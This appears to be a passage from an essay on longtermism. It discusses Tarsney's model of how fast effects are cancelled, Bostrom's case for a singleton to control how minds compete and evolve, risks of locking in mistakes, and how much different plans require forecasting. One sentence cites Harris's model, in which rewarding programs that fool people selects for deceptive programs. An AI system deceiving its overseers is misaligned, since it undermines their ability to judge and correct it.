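Cash transfers are worth 1 in every row. From the second row to the fourth, the value in the last column rises roughly ten thousandfold for each tenfold difference between the last two rates, because the effect lasts ten times as long on average and the settled volume has time to grow a thousand times as large.

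These figures come from a 2020 draft, which Tarsney later published in the journal *Synthese* as *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that he deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. Milder assumptions change the result a great deal. If the money bought one chance in ten billion of saving civilisation, and the solar system later held a hundred times as much value as today, the research would be the better choice in the steady state model at any rate below 0.02 a year.

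Nobody knows the true yearly rate at which effects are lost, and that uncertainty strengthens the case for the research. Suppose the rate is 99% likely to be 0.001 and 1% likely to be 0.00001. The chance that an effect lasts 10,000 years is then about 0.9%, almost all of which comes from the lower rate. If the rate were certainly 0.001, the chance would be about 200 times smaller.

Tarsney applies the same reasoning to his models. He assigns a 0.1% chance to people settling the stars, and small chances to a very low cancelling rate, very fast travel, and stars that power vast numbers of happy simulated minds. Even so, the research is worth at least 14 billion times as much as the cash. But he is uneasy about this result because the research's advantage might depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of about 10^−18. A planner who ignored chances that small would choose the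 cash.

### Competition as a source of cancelling events

One of Tarsney's examples of a cancelling event is the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth. He thinks replacements for humanity, from Earth or from space, would probably appear no more than once in a million years.

Competition could cancel the effects of other efforts much sooner. Tarsney expects the effects of attempts to reform institutions or change people's values to be cancelled at a higher rate than those of work against extinction. Later generations could undo such a reform, or introduce it themselves if the first attempt had failed.

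A head start may also help little. In the example of the careful and careless minds, doubling the careful minds' starting resources would delay their relative decline by only about 39 generations.

In other kinds of competition, a head start can last. When neither of two *Streptomyces* strains could invade the other, whichever was already common stayed common, so early help could decide the outcome. Early help also has lasting effects in a chaotic system, but beyond the prediction horizon nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad. A planner therefore needs to know how the competitors affect each other before deciding whether early help is worthwhile.

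### Controlling selection instead of forecasting it

If competition threatens to eliminate conscious or joyful minds, people could try to change what it favours. Bostrom considers two ways to do this, one of which is to prevent the more competitive variants from arising. He thinks this would fail, because even perfectly copied minds can change, and because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

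The other approach is to change the conditions of competition so that the minds we value can do well. For example, a government could tax uploads that outsource their abilities and subsidise those that keep them. Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect the minds we value. Powerful competitors might steal from these minds or influence the law, and the minds' own values might drift. Everyone who wanted joyful minds to survive would also be tempted to let others pay for it.

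One country could not do this alone for long. Suppose it has equal numbers of playful minds, which grow by 1% a year, and tireless workers, which grow by 2%. A tax that moves half a percentage point of growth from the workers to the playful minds lets both grow by 1.5%. This stops selection between the two kinds of mind within the country, but not selection between countries. If a neighbour that starts at the same size has only untaxed workers, it will be about 136 times as large as the first country after 1,000 years.

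Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could afford to be less productive because it would have no outside competitors. His examples include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine and a moral code that almost everyone accepts and enforces. A singleton could leave daily life mostly alone and allow experiments, stepping in only if an experiment threatened its basic rules.

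Assadi discusses how each of the three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future might arise:

- *World government.* Countries might hand over power gradually, or one might grow fast enough to conquer the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 15% during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar jump from 15% could leave one country with nearly everything. The government would also have to last. One that held together for a million years would cover only 0.2% of the next 500 million.
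- *Strong multilateral coordination.* In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for fishing spots and moving one spot along each day. They enforced the system themselves. States find this harder, because they hide information from each other and cannot easily bind themselves to keep a promise. They could deposit money that they would lose by cheating, or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. But shared machines can hide tricks. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote arms-inspection software that looked sound but could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a warhead.
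- *Strong defensive advantage.* Before farmers had ships that could cross the ocean, distance protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands. Defence may also be easier in space, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut off groups of galaxies from each other.

Bostrom's idea of a singleton includes strong multilateral coordination, but not a world of many independent groups that can all defend themselves. Such a world is therefore a possible exception to his claim that only a singleton would be enough. He would still count it as a serious loss if the defenders survived but their competitors took all the unclaimed resources.

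### The risk of fixing a mistake in place

A power strong enough to stop competition could also stop people from removing it. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its people would have no freer country to compare it with.

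Tarsney's calculation applies to mistakes as well as successes, so a planner who suppresses all change to make good choices last longer also makes bad ones last longer. If events that could undo a choice happen at a rate of 0.001 a year, a bad constitution has a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the singleton reduces that rate to 0.000001 a year, the chance rises to 99%.

Control also requires forecasting, because whoever sets the rules must predict what those rules will select for. Assadi notes that to choose its future, humanity would need coordination and a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences. In Harris's model, people fully control which programs reproduce but can still select for deception by rewarding programs that fool them. Rule-makers do have one advantage over an outside forecaster, because they can observe the results and adjust the rules, unless they have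 made the rules impossible to change.

Permanent stability is especially hard to check. Bostrom says that a singleton could be sure of its stability only if no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. Checking this means predicting that something will never happen, and Day's work on the 1918 influenza strain shows why running even a perfect model may not settle such a question. A planner who asks only for stability over the next century avoids that problem but not the others.

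Prevention may also fail. Assadi points out that if competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has, people have reason to doubt that good decisions can stop competition. He urges caution about trying to create a world government and suggests that coordination between independent powers may be more promising. Bostrom likewise separates the case for an eventual singleton from what policies to support now.

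### Comparing plans by what they must predict

Plans for the far future differ in how much they require a planner to foresee:

| Plan | What the planner must predict | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid extinction | That an action reduces the risk, and that survival is better on average than extinction | A later catastrophe, or a future with nothing of value in it |
| Keep options open | Which changes nobody will be able to reverse | Rivals who act while others wait |
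| Shape the rules of selection | Which traits the rules will favour, and how long people will enforce them | Competitors outside the rules, or ones that exploit them |
| Bet on a named outcome | Which form will win, and whether its victory will be good | A new variant, new rivals or a changed environment |

We can try to prevent extinction without forecasting which kinds of minds will prevail, and because extinction is hard to undo, preventing it can have a lasting effect. But the value of preventing it depends on how good we expect the future to be on average. Tarsney warns that civilisations may wander unpredictably between good and bad conditions, in which case their expected value could be close to zero. If survival were equally likely to lead to a future worth +100 or one worth −100, saving civilisation would add nothing on average. The estimate should also be lower if Bostrom's outsourcers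 are a likely outcome, because a world without consciousness might be worth no more than an empty one.

Keeping options open makes sense when people expect to learn more. Suppose a society must choose between two designs for its future and has a 50% chance of choosing the better one now. If it waits a century, it will have a 90% chance of choosing correctly, but rivals may impose the worse design in the meantime. Waiting is better if the risk of that happening is below about 44%.

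The philosopher Toby Ord recommends a plan of this kind in *The Precipice*. He wants humanity to first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time deciding what future it wants, a period he calls the Long Reflection. One objection, raised in the blog post, is that such plans can become an excuse to neglect present suffering. Such plans also need some protection from competition, since a group that stops to reflect may fall behind one that does not.

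Shaping the rules requires more foresight, but planners can try a rule on a small scale and see what it selects before applying it widely. They can also set an end date, so that a rule lapses unless people renew it. Both precautions make mistakes easier to correct, though a good rule could also lapse if it has an end date.

Betting on a named outcome requires the most foresight, but it can be reasonable over a short period in a stable environment. In the contest among 300 yeasts, the strains with the highest initial fitness in a given medium included every finalist. Over longer periods, a planner would also have to predict the mutations that separated the leaders.

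A confident forecast can do harm even before it fails. Popper said in an interview that he was caught for a time in what he called the trap of Communism. Its followers claimed to know scientifically that socialism was inevitable, so anyone who resisted seemed responsible for the extra deaths that resistance would cause. The forecast made opposition look like a crime and the leaders' mistakes seem minor.
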